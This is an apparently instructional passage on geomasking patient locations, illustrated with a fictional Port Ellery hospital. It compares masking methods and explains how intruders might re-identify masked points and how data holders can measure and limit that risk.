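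Publishing both versions of the tuberculosis data could reveal more than either version would alone. HHS considers a similar case, in which an expert prepares one file with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with broad locations and exact ages. Each file may be safe by itself, but a recipient who could match the rows would learn each person's detailed location and exact age. The expert therefore has to show that nobody can join the two files, or require recipients to sign an agreement with additional safeguards. For Port Ellery, showing that nobody can join them would mean checking every column the two versions share, since an unusual combination of test results could link a row in one to a row in the other.

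## Moving points on the map with a geomask

Unlike an area total, a geomask keeps a separate point for each patient. Armstrong, Rushton and Zimmerman introduced the method in *Geographically masking health data to preserve confidentiality* (1999), and geographers have since proposed more than a dozen versions. A hospital has to decide how far to move the points and where they may land, and both decisions affect what researchers can still learn from the map.

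### Moving all the points together

Some of the masks from 1999 transform all the points together. A shift adds the same amounts to every pair of coordinates. If the hospital adds 300 m east and 400 m north, every point moves √(300² + 400²) = 500 m. A rotation turns the pattern around a centre, so points farther from the centre move more. Turning the map by an angle θ moves a home at distance d from the centre by 2d × sin(θ/2). With a turn of 10 degrees, a home 1 km from the centre moves 174 m, and a home at the centre doesn't move.

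Shifts and rotations preserve the distances between patients exactly, so a cluster keeps its shape. But the points no longer line up with anything else on the map, such as a brewery or a census boundary, and Zandbergen gives this as the main reason few researchers use these masks. Swanlund and Schuurman add in *MaskMyPy* (2025) that an intruder who identifies a few of the homes may be able to recover all the others, because every point moved in the same way.

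Such a mask can still help a hospital share data with one outside specialist. Ajayakumar and colleagues built Privy, a tool that shifts and rotates the points to a different place. The specialist searches the moved points for clusters, and the hospital then moves the resulting hot spots back to their real locations.

### Moving each point separately

Armstrong, Rushton and Zimmerman also described random perturbation, which moves each point in its own random direction and by its own random distance, up to a maximum. Identifying one home therefore doesn't reveal how far the others moved. Kwan, Casas and Schmitz tested another version in 2004, in which the direction is random but the distance is always the same, so each masked point lies on a circle around its true home.

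A geomask that moves points "at random within 500 m" can work in two ways. It can pick any spot in the circle around the original point with equal probability, which makes long moves more common because most of a circle's area is near its edge. Or it can pick any distance from 0 to 500 m with equal probability. The first method moves 1% of points less than 50 m, and the second moves 10%. Among the 2,000 patients in Port Ellery's Area 12, that is about 20 people with the first method and 200 with the second.

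Gaussian displacement draws the move from a bell curve instead, so short moves are common, long ones are rare and there is no fixed maximum. In *A context sensitive approach to anonymizing spatial surveillance data*, Cassa, Grannis and colleagues (2006) used wider curves where fewer people live. They also tried a curve with two peaks, which makes very short moves less likely.

Donut masking sets a minimum distance as well as a maximum, which rules out very short moves. Stinchcomb presented the method at a conference in 2004, and Hampton, Fitch and colleagues (*Mapping Health Data*, 2010) tested it on simulated outbreaks. In the Port Ellery table, record 1 moved 400 m, which would fit a donut of 200 to 500 m.

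The average displacement depends on the settings and on how the software draws the new point:

| How the mask draws the new point | Mean displacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance R | R | 500 m if R = 500 m |
| Circle of radius R, evenly by area | 2R/3 | 333 m if R = 500 m |
| Circle of radius R, evenly by distance | R/2 | 250 m if R = 500 m |
| Gaussian, with standard deviation σ both east–west and north–south | σ√(π/2), about 1.25σ | 376 m if σ = 300 m |
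| Donut from a to b, evenly by area | (2/3) × (b³ − a³)/(b² − a²) | 371 m for 200 to 500 m |
| Donut from a to b, evenly by distance | (a + b)/2 | 350 m for 200 to 500 m |

The formula for a donut sampled by area comes from dividing it into thin rings. A ring's area is proportional to its radius r, so the chance of landing in it is too. The mean displacement is therefore the integral of r² from a to b, divided by the integral of r:

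mean = [(b³ − a³)/3] / [(b² − a²)/2]

For a donut of 200 to 500 m, the numerator is (125,000,000 − 8,000,000)/3 = 39,000,000 and the denominator is (250,000 − 40,000)/2 = 105,000. Dividing gives a mean distance of about 371 m. Setting a to zero turns the donut into a full circle, with a mean distance of 2b/3.

In Hampton and colleagues' test, setting a minimum distance made clusters only slightly harder to detect. They simulated three maps, each with about 2,500 scattered cases and 150 cases in clusters, and masked them repeatedly with and without the minimum. To measure privacy, they counted the people living within the distance that each point had moved. Adding the minimum raised the average count by 43% to 111%. It reduced the share of cluster cases that SaTScan found by at most 4.8%.

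That 4.8% is the extra loss compared with ordinary random perturbation, not with the true locations. The clusters were also circular, the shape SaTScan was set to detect, so the test was easier than finding a real outbreak along a road or a river.

### More distance where fewer people live

Since the same move protects people less in the countryside than in a city, Kwan, Casas and Schmitz made the maximum distance larger where fewer people live. Hampton and colleagues calculated the distances from the number of people they wanted around each point. If the local density is D and a circle should contain k people or homes, its radius has to be

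R = √(k / (πD))

Suppose Area 12 covers 8 km², which gives it 2,000 homes per km². A donut with 100 homes inside its inner circle and 1,000 inside its outer circle would have radii of 126 and 399 m. In farmland with 20 homes per km², the radii would be 1.3 and 4 km. They are ten times greater because the density is a hundred times lower.

The formula assumes that homes are spread evenly across the area, which isn't true of Area 12 if much of the land belongs to the brewery and the docks. Allshouse, Fitch and colleagues (2010), in *Geomasking sensitive health data and privacy protection*, checked the assumption with the emergency services' address list for Orange County, North Carolina, which has 62,675 homes. They set the minimum distance so that each home should move past at least five others, but in some census areas 7.5% of homes moved past fewer. The worst results were around Chapel Hill,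 where blocks of flats stand among houses and woodland.

When Allshouse and colleagues raised the setting from 5 homes to 15, only 340 homes in the county (0.54%) still moved past fewer than five others. They recommend tripling the setting when the real distribution of homes is unknown. Because the number of homes depends on area, tripling it multiplies the distance by √3, or about 1.7.

Another solution is to use merged census areas instead of circles. Kounadi and Leitner merge neighbouring areas until each has enough people, then move every point to a random place in its merged area. Charleux and Schofield (2020), in *True spatial k-anonymity*, object that this can move some points farther than necessary, because an area that already has enough people may still absorb a smaller neighbour. They instead build a separate merged area around each patient and stop adding to it as soon as it has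 enough people.

### Addresses, street corners and boundaries

Moving a patient's point at random can put it in a lake. Location swapping, described in *The location swapping method for geomasking* (Zhang, Freundschuh and colleagues, 2015), prevents this by moving the point to a randomly chosen residential address within a circle around the patient's home. Despite the name, no other point moves to the patient's home in exchange. A donut version excludes addresses closer to the home than half the circle's radius.

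Zhang and colleagues tested swapping in three US counties with maximum distances of 200 to 800 m. After swapping, 85% to 89% of the points kept their original land type (urban or not), compared with 80% to 81% after random perturbation. Swapping also kept the points about as tightly grouped as before, while random perturbation spread them out slightly.

But location swapping puts every masked point on somebody's home. A reader who doesn't know that the points have moved may conclude that the people there have the illness. Any mask that can move a point onto a house carries this risk, but with swapping it applies to every record. A clear notice on the map would help, though copies may circulate without it.

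Street masking moves points to road junctions and dead ends instead. Swanlund, Schuurman and colleagues (2020), in *Street masking*, designed it to use only OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that the software downloads automatically. The main setting is the number of junctions to consider, which they call the search depth:

1. The software moves the patient's point to the nearest junction or dead end.
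2. It finds the nearest 20, say, measured along the roads.
3. It calculates the average road distance to those 20.
4. It moves the point to whichever of them is closest to that average distance.

Junctions are usually farther apart where fewer people live, so points move farther there without the method needing population data. A point also can't cross a river unless there is a bridge nearby. The drawback is that a user can't tell from the search depth how many metres the points will move. A depth of 20 moved points a median of 217 m in Vancouver and 280 m in Kamloops, a smaller Canadian city that stretches along river valleys.

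Swanlund and colleagues compared the method with a donut of fixed size and with one scaled to population density. They chose settings that gave similar median displacements within each city.

| City and mask | Average move | Longest move | Points on the same type of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, street | 221 m | 721 m | 82.7% |
| Vancouver, fixed donut | 207 m | 275 m | 82.3% |
| Vancouver, density-scaled donut | 228 m | 4.3 km | 83.0% |
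| Kamloops, street | 320 m | 5.1 km | 70.9% |
| Kamloops, fixed donut | 261 m | 350 m | 68.0% |
| Kamloops, density-scaled donut | 638 m | 27.8 km | 63.2% |

The masks performed similarly in dense Vancouver. In Kamloops, the density-scaled donut moved some points many kilometres, probably because a few census areas there are large and almost empty but lie beside crowded ones. The fixed donut avoided these long moves but left more points with few addresses nearby. The land results may make street masking look slightly better than it is, because the land map had no category for roads and so counted a junction as part of the surrounding block.

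Voronoi masking, which Seidl, Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2015, needs no outside data. The software divides the map into one cell per patient, containing every place closer to that patient than to any other in the file. It then moves each point to the nearest edge of its cell. In *Privacy risk in GeoData*, a 2024 survey of masking methods, Abdollahi Lorestani, Ranbaduge and Rakotoarivelo count it as an advantage that some neighbouring patients end up on the same spot.

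The nearest edge is always halfway to the nearest other patient, so the mean displacement is half the average distance between nearest neighbours. If patients are scattered at random with a density of λ per km², that is 1/(4√λ) km. This comes to only 16 m for all 2,000 patients in Area 12, but about 200 m for a file of 12 tuberculosis patients in the same borough. The displacement depends on how many patients are in the file rather than how many people live nearby, so a large file may need a different mask.

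### What happens to clusters and distances

A mask has little effect on patterns that are much larger than the distance it moves the points. In the test by Cassa and colleagues, moving points by an average of 250 m reduced the share of cluster cases that the software found by less than 4%. Zandbergen describes a study of burglaries in which moves of up to 250 m had very minor effects on measures of clustering.

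Smaller patterns are likely to disappear. If ten patients live on one 100 m street, a donut mask that moves each point 200 to 500 m scatters them over an area about a kilometre across. The hospital may then need to search for clusters itself, using the true points.

Heat maps depend on a search radius, the distance over which the software averages nearby cases. Another study that Zandbergen reviews found that results changed substantially once points moved more than a fifth of this radius. By that rule, a mask that moves points up to 500 m needs a search radius of at least 2.5 km, which is too wide to show differences between neighbouring streets.

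Geomasking affects distances to a pollution source differently. If a home is several kilometres from the brewery, moving its point directly towards or away from the brewery changes the distance by the full displacement, while moving it sideways hardly changes the distance. Averaged over all directions, the change is 2/π, or about 64%, of the displacement. With a mean displacement of 371 m, the distance will be too long or too short by roughly 240 m on average.

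Masking almost always makes homes very close to the brewery appear farther from it. If a patient lives 50 m away and the mask moves every point at least 200 m, the masked point is always at least 150 m from the brewery. The most exposed patients all appear less exposed than they are, so a study could underestimate the brewery's effect or miss it. Measuring the distance before masking avoids this problem.

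### Points that land in the wrong neighbourhood

When researchers attach census figures to masked points, some patients get the figures for the wrong area. *Geospatial Imprecision With Constraints for Precision Public Health* (Harris and Delcher, 2024) measured how often this happens with poverty rates. It used a million records covering several US states, and 58,102 deaths recorded by the medical examiner of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Its mask, called a pinwheel, moves each point in a random direction by a distance that varies with the angle.

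This table shows how many of the Cook County points ended up in a different census area. Tracts usually have 1,200 to 8,000 residents, block groups are smaller, and blocks are the smallest areas the census uses.

| Maximum move | Different block | Different block group | Different tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 47.7% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| 500 m | 85.4% | 50.7% | 33% |
| 1,000 m | 91.9% | 70.4% | 53.3% |

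Among records whose poverty rate changed after masking, Harris and Delcher report mean differences of 6.5 to 11.7 percentage points. These are large compared with a national poverty rate of 11.5%, but both ends of the range come from moves too short to protect anyone. The 11.7 is an average of 18 records out of a million, with a maximum move of 1 m, and the 6.5 is an average of 193 records, with a maximum of 10 m.

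When the maximum displacement was 1,000 m, the poverty rate changed for 22.4% of the records in the multi-state file, by an average of 7.3 percentage points, and for 53.1% of those in Cook County, by an average of 8.3 points. Averaged over all the records, including the unchanged ones, the change was about 1.6 points in the multi-state file and 4.4 in Cook County. The average for a whole file may look acceptable even when many individual patients have a badly wrong poverty rate.

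The mask also changed where hot spots appeared. Harris and Delcher mapped suicides in Cook County by census tract, then repeated the analysis after moving the points by up to 1,000 m. False hot spots appeared, including one that extended into Lake Michigan. One real hot spot vanished, and two separate ones merged. A health department using the masked map could have sent prevention workers to the wrong neighbourhoods.

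Their solution is for the software to redraw any point that lands outside the patient's original census area until one falls inside. The data holder chooses the type of area, from a block to a whole state. If they choose the tract, every patient keeps the right poverty rate and the tract-level hot spots stay the same.

Keeping points in their original areas also shortens the moves. In one tract with 33 deaths, the average displacement fell from 482 m to 217 m. The restriction can also make a mask impossible to apply. The smallest census blocks cover about 2,800 m², roughly a square 53 m on a side, so no point in such a block could move 200 m and stay inside. The restriction also lets an intruder learn which area each patient lives in.

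Hampton and colleagues had already kept points inside their block groups, so the restriction was not new. A researcher who needs only the tract doesn't need the points, because the hospital could publish each patient's tract or attach the poverty rate before masking. Harris and Delcher consider attaching the figures first but note that some health agencies lack the skills to do it. Masked points are worth the extra risk only if the researcher also wants to study patterns within or across tracts.

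### Choosing a mask

The choice should start with the analysis that has to survive.

| What the researcher needs | A suitable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of clusters, without other map layers | Shift or rotate all the points | A few recovered homes may reveal the rest |
| Clusters a kilometre or more across | Donut or location swapping | Smaller clusters disappear |
| Distance to a source | Rounded distances, measured before masking | Each distance places the home on a ring around the source |
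| Poverty or other area statistics | Figures attached before masking, or points kept in their area | Both can reveal the area |
| Points in realistic places | Location swapping or street masking | Swapping can implicate a neighbour |

An exact poverty rate can reveal the area because it may belong to only one tract in the city. The hospital should round it or give a range. Publishing measured distances alongside masked points is also risky, because a home must lie at the measured distance from the source and close enough to the masked point for the mask to have moved it there.

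Where homes are evenly spread, a donut of fixed size is simple and works about as well as the alternatives. Where dense and empty land are mixed, the hospital should use location swapping if it has a reliable list of real addresses, and street masking if it doesn't. Some points may also land in Port Ellery's harbour. The hospital could redraw them, but that would move every patient on the quay inland, and a real cluster along the waterfront would appear several streets away from it. Location swapping has the same problem, since all the addresses are inland too.

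National and regional borders need a check like the one for census areas. A point moved across a border may put a patient under a different health authority or outside the study. Zandbergen mentions a published map of cancer patients in Minnesota on which the random moves placed some cases outside the study area.

### Comparing masks with MaskMyPy

A mask that worked well in one city may not work in another, so the hospital has to test the options on its own data. MaskMyPy, a free Python package that Swanlund and Schuurman describe, makes this easier. It includes donut masking, location swapping, street masking and Voronoi masking, and users can add their own masks.

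A user loads the true points and lists the masks and settings to try. A component called the Atlas runs each combination and records how far the points moved, how much their clustering changed and how many addresses each point could have come from. The user can then discard results below a chosen level of privacy and sort the rest by how much the masking damaged the data.

Swanlund and Schuurman used the software to show how much a mask's measured protection depends on chance. They applied the same donut mask, which moves each point 20 to 200 m, 50 times to the same 100 invented points in Vancouver. The share of points with at least 50 possible addresses ranged from 35% to 53%. With 5,000 points, it stayed between 44% and 47%. A single test on a small file can therefore make a mask look much better or worse than it is. The hospital should run many tests but release only one version, because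 averaging each point's position across several versions would give a location closer to the true home.

### Why few researchers use masks

In 2014, Kounadi and Leitner found that about half of the maps of sensitive data in journal articles had no mask. Swanlund and colleagues suggest that many researchers don't know the risk, and that those who do face poor documentation and have to search for population or address data. The major mapping programs have no masking functions. Ajayakumar and colleagues describe sharing locations safely as "a confusing and often unobtainable task" for many health organisations.

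Even researchers who use a mask often say little about it. Zandbergen found several papers that described the points only as "jittered", without giving a distance. A reader of such a map can't tell whether a cluster 300 m wide is real. Zandbergen also notes that funding agencies give no guidance on which masks to use or how to use them.

MaskMyPy removes some of these obstacles but requires programming skills. People who can't program can use MaskMy.XYZ, a website that applies a donut mask to small files in the user's own browser, or GeoPriv, a plug-in for the free mapping program QGIS. With any of these tools, a hospital still has to work out how much privacy its patients need and how large a cluster its researchers are looking for, because the settings depend on both.

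## Checking whether masked points can be traced back

How well a masked point hides a home depends on the neighbourhood and on what an intruder already knows, as well as on how far the point was moved. If a hospital moves a patient's point 400 m, an intruder may be left with a thousand possible homes or only one. Cremer, Jehmlich and Lenz (2025), in *Extension of Spatial k-Anonymity*, classify intruders by their knowledge and propose a way to count the remaining candidate homes for each type.

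### Eight kinds of search

An intruder who wants to find out who has HIV can start from a masked point and look for the home it came from, while one who wants to know a neighbour's diagnosis can start from the neighbour's home and look for the masked point. In each case the intruder may or may not have participation knowledge, and may or may not know how the mask works, which gives eight scenarios.

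An intruder who doesn't know the mask will probably match a masked point to the nearest home, or a home to the nearest masked point. To identify many patients at once, the intruder can use software to pair all the points with homes in the way that minimizes the total distance. An intruder who knows the mask can work out which homes a point could have come from, or where the mask could have put a known home.

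Cremer and colleagues assume the intruder has already used the other columns to discard records that don't fit. So a hospital that publishes age and sex has to count candidates separately for each combination of the two.

### Four ways to count candidates

The scheme has four counts, each for a different combination of starting point and knowledge of the mask. Every count includes the patient's own home or point.

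| Count | Intruder starts from | Knows the mask? | What the data holder counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-original | A masked point | No | Homes at least as close to the masked point as the patient's real home |
| k-original, method-related | A masked point | Yes | Homes from which the mask could have moved the point |
| k-moved | A known home | No | Masked points at least as close to the home as the patient's own |
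| k-moved, method-related | A known home | Yes | Masked points in the area where the mask could have put the patient |

B is the set of all homes in the city, A is the set of patients' homes, and A′ is the set of masked points. A patient's home is a, its masked point is a′, and r is the distance between the two. The function d gives the distance between two places, and #{…} is the number of items in a set.

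k-original = #{y in B : d(a′, y) ≤ r}

k-original, method-related = #{y in B : y lies in E′(a′)}

k-moved = #{y in A′ : d(a, y) ≤ r}

k-moved, method-related = #{y in A′ : y lies in E(a)}

E(a) is the area where the mask could put the point for a patient who lives at a, and E′(a′) is the area from which it could have moved a point to a′. For a donut of fixed size, both are rings of the same size, one around the home and the other around the masked point. If the intruder knows who took part and where they live, A replaces B in the first two counts. The last two counts stay the same because they already cover only points in the file.

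The counts can differ greatly for the same patient. The hospital moved record 1 in the Port Ellery table by 400 m. With 2,000 homes per km², about 1,000 homes lie within 400 m of her masked point, so k-original is about 1,000. But an intruder who knows her address only has to choose among the points in the table. The four points in Area 12 lie 356 m (record 3), 400 m (her own), 444 m (record 2) and 451 m (record 4) from her home.

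That makes her k-moved 2. An intruder who picked the nearest point would choose record 3 and be wrong. An intruder who knew that the mask was a 200 to 500 m donut would see that any of the four points could be the original, so the method-related count is 4. If the intruder also knew that she was a woman, only records 1 and 2 would remain. Her own point is the closer of the two, so k-moved would fall to 1 and the intruder would find her record on the first guess.

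### What "spatial k-anonymity" measures

Cremer and colleagues argue that spatial k-anonymity, the usual measure for masked points, is the same as k-moved. The definition they cite counts the masked points that are no farther from a patient's home than the patient's own masked point, as k-moved does. It therefore covers only an intruder who starts from a known home and doesn't know the mask, so a high value doesn't show that patients are protected from someone who starts from a masked point or knows how the hospital moved it.

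Other researchers use the same name for different counts. Wang and Kwan count homes around the masked point, which is k-original. Allshouse and colleagues count homes around the true home, which matches none of the four. In *Measuring the impact of spatial perturbations*, Broen, Trangucci and Zelner (2021) criticize researchers for applying the measure inconsistently, but they also describe it in two ways, first with the circle around the true home and then around the masked point.

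The choice matters most near water or open land. Suppose a patient lives on a straight quay in Port Ellery and the mask moves the point 400 m directly out into the harbour. About 500 homes lie within 400 m of the real home, all of them inland. But no home is closer to the masked point than the patient's own, so k-original is 1. An intruder who knows that the mask is a 200 to 500 m donut could draw that ring around the masked point and would find about 80 homes in the part that covers land.

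Not all of these numbers give an intruder a 1/k chance of picking the right home. A k-original or k-moved of 2 means that the second nearest candidate is the right one, but the intruder can't tell to stop there because they don't know how far the point moved. The method-related counts are closer to a probability. If the mask draws points evenly by area, every home in the ring is equally likely to be the right one, but if it draws them evenly by distance, a home 200 m from the masked point is 2.5 times as likely as one 500 m away.

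In the quay example, an informed intruder has about a 1 in 80 chance of finding the right home, while a naive one finds it by luck. The hospital should still move that point again, because a curious reader is most likely to try matching it to the nearest home.

### The same donut in a city and in the countryside

A donut of 200 to 500 m covers

π × (0.5² − 0.2²) = 0.66 km²

For an intruder who knows the mask, the number of candidate homes is this area multiplied by the density of homes. If the intruder also knows who took part, only participants' homes remain candidates. The table assumes that homes are evenly spread and that 5% of them have a participant.

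| | 1,000 homes per km² | 20 homes per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the ring | 660 | 13 |
| Other participants' homes in the ring | 33 | 0.66 |

With an average of 0.66 other participants in the ring, many rural patients have none. If there are 13 other homes, each with a 5% chance of having a participant, the chance that none does is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. In those cases the intruder can be certain. Averaged over all rural patients, an intruder who picked at random from the participants in the ring would be right about 73% of the time.

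Few intruders have a full list of participants, though a former staff member might. A neighbour who knows of only one participant can do almost as well by starting from that person's home and looking for masked points in the ring around it. That ring contains about 33 other patients' masked points in the city and 0.66 in the countryside. A hospital that tells its ethics committee that each patient is hidden among 660 homes therefore overstates the protection against a neighbour by a factor of about 20.

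Age and sex reduce the number of candidates further. If women in their thirties make up 6% of the file, as they do among the 2,000 patients in Area 12, an intruder looking for one of them in the city would find about two others in the ring. To cover 660 homes in the countryside, the donut would have to run from about 1.4 to 3.5 km, and even then the neighbour would have only 33 other points to rule out before using age and sex.

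Broen and colleagues applied seven kinds of mask, most with more than one setting, to the homes of 4,050 people who died in Lawrence, Massachusetts, between 1911 and 1913. They counted only people in the file, because they had locations only for the deaths. No mask gave every point a count of at least 10, a modest minimum, and most left more than 6% of the points below that. Many of the masks' moves were only 50 m or less. Counting every home in the city would have given much higher numbers.

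### How much to reveal about the mask

Cremer and colleagues advise data holders not to tell users the minimum value they set for k-original or k-moved. If a hospital announces that k-moved is at least 10 for everyone, an intruder who starts from a known home can rule out the nine nearest masked points. If all nine lie in the ring, this would reduce 34 candidates to 25, or 12 to three.

Researchers, however, need to know how the data holder moved the points. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which cover many low- and middle-income countries, publish their rule. According to *GeoAdjust* (2023), the DHS move each group of households in a random direction, by up to 2 km in towns. In the countryside, the limit is 5 km for 99% of groups and 10 km for the rest. *GeoAdjust* describes software that uses this rule to correct maps for the displacement, and *Fast geostatistical inference under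 positional uncertainty* (2022) presents a similar method. Both treat the true location as unknown and account for how likely the mask was to move each possible location to the published point.

*Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) corrects for masking by treating every spot within 2 km of an urban point as equally likely to be the true location. But the DHS draw the distance evenly between 0 and 2 km, so half of the urban groups move less than 1 km and stay within the inner quarter of the circle's area. An intruder could use the same calculation to rank homes, and one who applied the DHS rule correctly would concentrate on the nearer ones. With DHS data, this would lead to a group of households, not to one person.

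The hospital can follow the advice and still help researchers, because they can correct for the mask if they know the distances and how the software draws them, even without the minimum k. But if the hospital redraws every point that falls short of the minimum, the redrawing becomes part of the mask, and a correction that ignores it will be slightly wrong. The error will matter little if the hospital redraws only a few points.

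Keeping the minimum secret gives weak protection, because hospitals tend to choose from a few familiar values, such as 5, 10 or 11, and an intruder can try each. It is safer to choose a mask that leaves enough candidates even if the intruder knows every setting. Zimmerman and Pavlik (2008), in *Quantifying the effects of mask metadata disclosure and multiple releases*, compare levels of disclosure by calculating, for each one, the area of the region that contains the true home with a given probability.

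### Averaging several masked copies

Someone who knows the mask can narrow a home's possible locations to a ring, and can narrow them much further with several differently masked copies of the same data. Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008), in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*, created 10,000 artificial patients in Boston and masked their homes 50 times with a Gaussian mask. In a single copy, the points were an average of 0.69 km from the true homes. Averaging each patient's positions over 10 copies reduced the error to about 0.2 km, and averaging over 50 copies reduced it to about 0.1 km. A mask that moved points to random places within a square gave nearly the same result.

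The random errors cancel out because some copies put a patient too far east and others too far west. Suppose the error in the east coordinate averages zero and has a variance of σ² in each copy. If the copies are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n errors has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

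The standard deviation is therefore σ/√n. The same holds for the north coordinate, so the typical distance from home also falls in proportion to 1/√n. This predicts an error of 0.69/√10 = 0.22 km for 10 copies and 0.69/√50 = 0.10 km for 50, which matches the simulation. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, and it cuts the area to search, and so the number of homes in it, to a quarter.

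A donut mask's minimum distance doesn't prevent this. By the same reasoning, the average of 10 copies masked with a 200 to 500 m donut would be roughly 110 m from the true home, closer than the 200 m minimum. The intruder could also narrow the search to the area where the rings around all 10 points overlap, since the home must lie in each ring.

A hospital is unlikely to publish 50 copies on purpose, but a website that masks the data again for each request would let anyone collect them. A file released every month could also provide many copies for patients who stay in it. The intruder also has to know which points belong to the same patient. A shared record number makes that easy, so Cassa and colleagues suggest giving every record a new random number in each release. An intruder could still match a patient's records by an unusual combination of age, sex and diagnosis.

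Their other remedy is to make each new version from the previous masked version, never from the true addresses. Suppose the hospital prepares one file for a research partner and a more heavily masked one for the public:

partner's point = home + first error

public point = partner's point + second error = home + first error + second error

Both points contain the first error, so averaging can't remove it. Someone who obtained both files would do best to ignore the public one, because it adds nothing to what the partner already knows. Even if the hospital made many public versions this way, their average would only approach the partner's points.

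The method can only make points less accurate. If another partner later needs more accurate points, the hospital has to go back to the true addresses, and the new error will be independent of the old ones. If everyone needs the same accuracy, it is simpler to mask each home once and reuse the stored result in every release.

Zimmerman (2008) pointed out in *A relevant reference*, a comment on the paper, that he and Pavlik had already published more general mathematical results on repeated releases. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one simulation.

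### A published map is also a copy

If the hospital gives researchers one masked file and masks the points again for a map in a journal, an intruder can average the two positions of each point. Printing the points as dots hardly blurs them. In the Boston test, software recovered 79% of buildings exactly. *No Place to Hide* (2006), a letter with the first results of that test, also reports a search of five major medical journals from 1994 to 2005, which found 19 articles with maps that plotted more than 19,000 patient addresses in total.

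Even with the coarse web image in that test, Brownstein and colleagues calculated that an intruder would have to consider only about eight buildings per patient on average, and no more than 20 for 93% of patients.

Newer software is far more accurate. *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* (2026) describes AutoLocate, a method that recovered points from images of dot maps with an average error of 1 to 2 m. When the researchers rounded the coordinates to about 11 m before drawing the maps, the error rose only to between 3.5 and 5.7 m. Some overlapping dots were harder to separate. These maps differed from the Boston ones, so the errors can't be compared exactly. Still, neither low resolution nor slight rounding is a substitute for masking.

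If the dots show masked points, the software recovers only the masked positions, so the intruder has as many candidates as with the file. An old map of true locations is much more dangerous, because an intruder could match its dots to the masked points and undo the mask. Before releasing a masked file, the hospital should check whether anyone has published a map of the same patients.

The four counts measure only how hard it is to find the right person. They don't cover the risk that a masked point will implicate someone else, which Seidl, Jankowski and Nara (2018) also warn about.

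### Many points from the same home

A single file can have the same weakness as repeated copies if it contains many points for one person and the mask moves each point separately. Gao, Rao and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Exploring the effectiveness of geomasking techniques*, using more than 38,000 tweets that 93 frequent Twitter users had posted with exact coordinates. They compared the tweets with aerial photographs and identified what appeared to be the homes of 70 users and the workplaces of 60. They then masked the tweets and searched for clusters with standard software.

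After the mask moved every tweet by a random distance of up to 1 km, the most central tweet in the cluster was still a median of 42 m from the user's home. For workplaces, the median was 90 m. The square-root rule explains why these distances are so small. Users had an average of about 96 night-time tweets from home, and averaging 96 moves of up to 1 km should leave an error of about 50 m.

Replacing each tweet's location with the centre of its traffic zone, a small area that transport planners use, protected homes better. The median error was about 400 m because every tweet from one home moved to the same place, so averaging the locations could not reduce the error.

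The clustering software found no homes after the strongest Gaussian mask, and Gao and colleagues conclude that Gaussian masks can work better. But that mask moved the tweets by roughly 5 to 10 km, which is too far for most local research. An intruder who could tell which tweets came from home might still locate the home to within a kilometre by averaging those tweets' positions. This would be difficult in practice, because nearly half of the night-time tweets came from elsewhere.

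The users hadn't confirmed their addresses, so the 42 m is the distance to a home that the researchers had inferred from the same tweets. The researchers had also picked people who posted often, and someone with three tweets would be much harder to find. But health data can contain as many points per person. A study that tracks patients by GPS collects thousands of points for each, and a file of ambulance calls may include the same address dozens of times. Masking each address once and using that masked point for every record from it prevents anyone from recovering the address by averaging.

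Several places can still identify a patient when each has only one masked point. Wang and Kwan propose combining the risks:

P(identified) = h + (1 − h) × Σ (t/24) × p

Here h is the chance that an intruder finds the home, p is the chance of finding another place the person goes, and t is the hours spent there each day. For example, a person's home might be one of 20 candidates, their workplace, where they spend 8 hours a day, one of 10, and the shop where they spend an hour a day one of 5. The risk is 5% from the home alone and about 9% from all three places. Weighting by time is a rough assumption, and the formula probably understates the risk, because an intruder who has several possible homes and workplaces can look for a person connected with one of each.

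### Working out what kind of place someone visited

An intruder may learn something sensitive from a masked visit without finding the exact address. In *Where You Go Is Who You Are*, Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues (2023) tried to infer people's habits from visits logged in New York and Tokyo on Foursquare, an app for sharing one's location. They moved each location at random and trained a program to guess which of 12 categories the place belonged to, such as nightlife or a spiritual centre. The program, a collection of decision trees rather than a language model, used the time of each visit and a public list of nearby places. The researchers then added up its guesses to build a profile of how often each person went to each kind of place.

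To see how revealing the profiles were, the researchers compared them with every user's true profile. With moves of up to 100 m, the typical user was 11 times as likely to be matched correctly as by random guessing. This fell to 3.7 times with moves of up to 200 m and 2.1 times with up to 400 m.

Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that the risk becomes negligible at around 200 m. That may be true for most users, but some differ widely from the median. When points were moved by up to 100 m, about a fifth of users were at least 250 times as likely to be matched correctly as by chance. Even with moves of up to 1.2 km, the right person was among the five closest matches more than 10% of the time, mostly because the times of the visits remained in the data.

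Masking protected people less when the researchers scaled the moves to the surroundings. They moved points less in areas with many listed places and more in areas with few, keeping the average limit at 200 m, and their measure of profiling success rose from 0.23 to 0.27. They think the weaker protection in busy areas outweighed the stronger protection elsewhere. A geomask that scales distances to the number of homes could have a similar problem if patients mostly visit busy city centres.

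The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the logged visits and the list of nearby places came from the same app. The program did much worse with places from OpenStreetMap. The researchers left out homes and workplaces, so the results don't show how well a mask hides an address. Matching a profile to a person also requires a list of true profiles, which few intruders would have.

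Such attacks may be getting easier to carry out. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) describe AI agents as an emerging and scalable threat to detailed data on people's movements in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*.

None of this applies to the six-row Port Ellery table, which has one home point per patient and no visits. If the hospital wanted to release GPS tracks from a study of exercise and asthma, it would have to make the times less exact as well as move the points. It should also consider removing visits to places such as clinics and churches, since a stop every Sunday at ten suggests a church even if the masked point is a kilometre away.

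## Noise with a provable limit, synthetic data and restricted access

The hospital has to guess what an intruder knows to count the candidates for a masked point. Differential privacy doesn't need this guess, because it limits how much a release can reveal about any one person, whatever the intruder already knows. It does this by adding random errors, called noise, to what the data holder publishes. Geo-indistinguishability applies the same idea to points on a map. Where neither suits the data, the hospital can publish artificial records or keep the real ones and control who works with them.

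### A limit on what one record can change

Suppose the hospital could calculate a result twice, once with a particular patient's record and once without it. Differential privacy requires every possible published result to be almost equally likely in both cases:

P(result | patient in the file) ≤ e^ε × P(result | patient not in the file)

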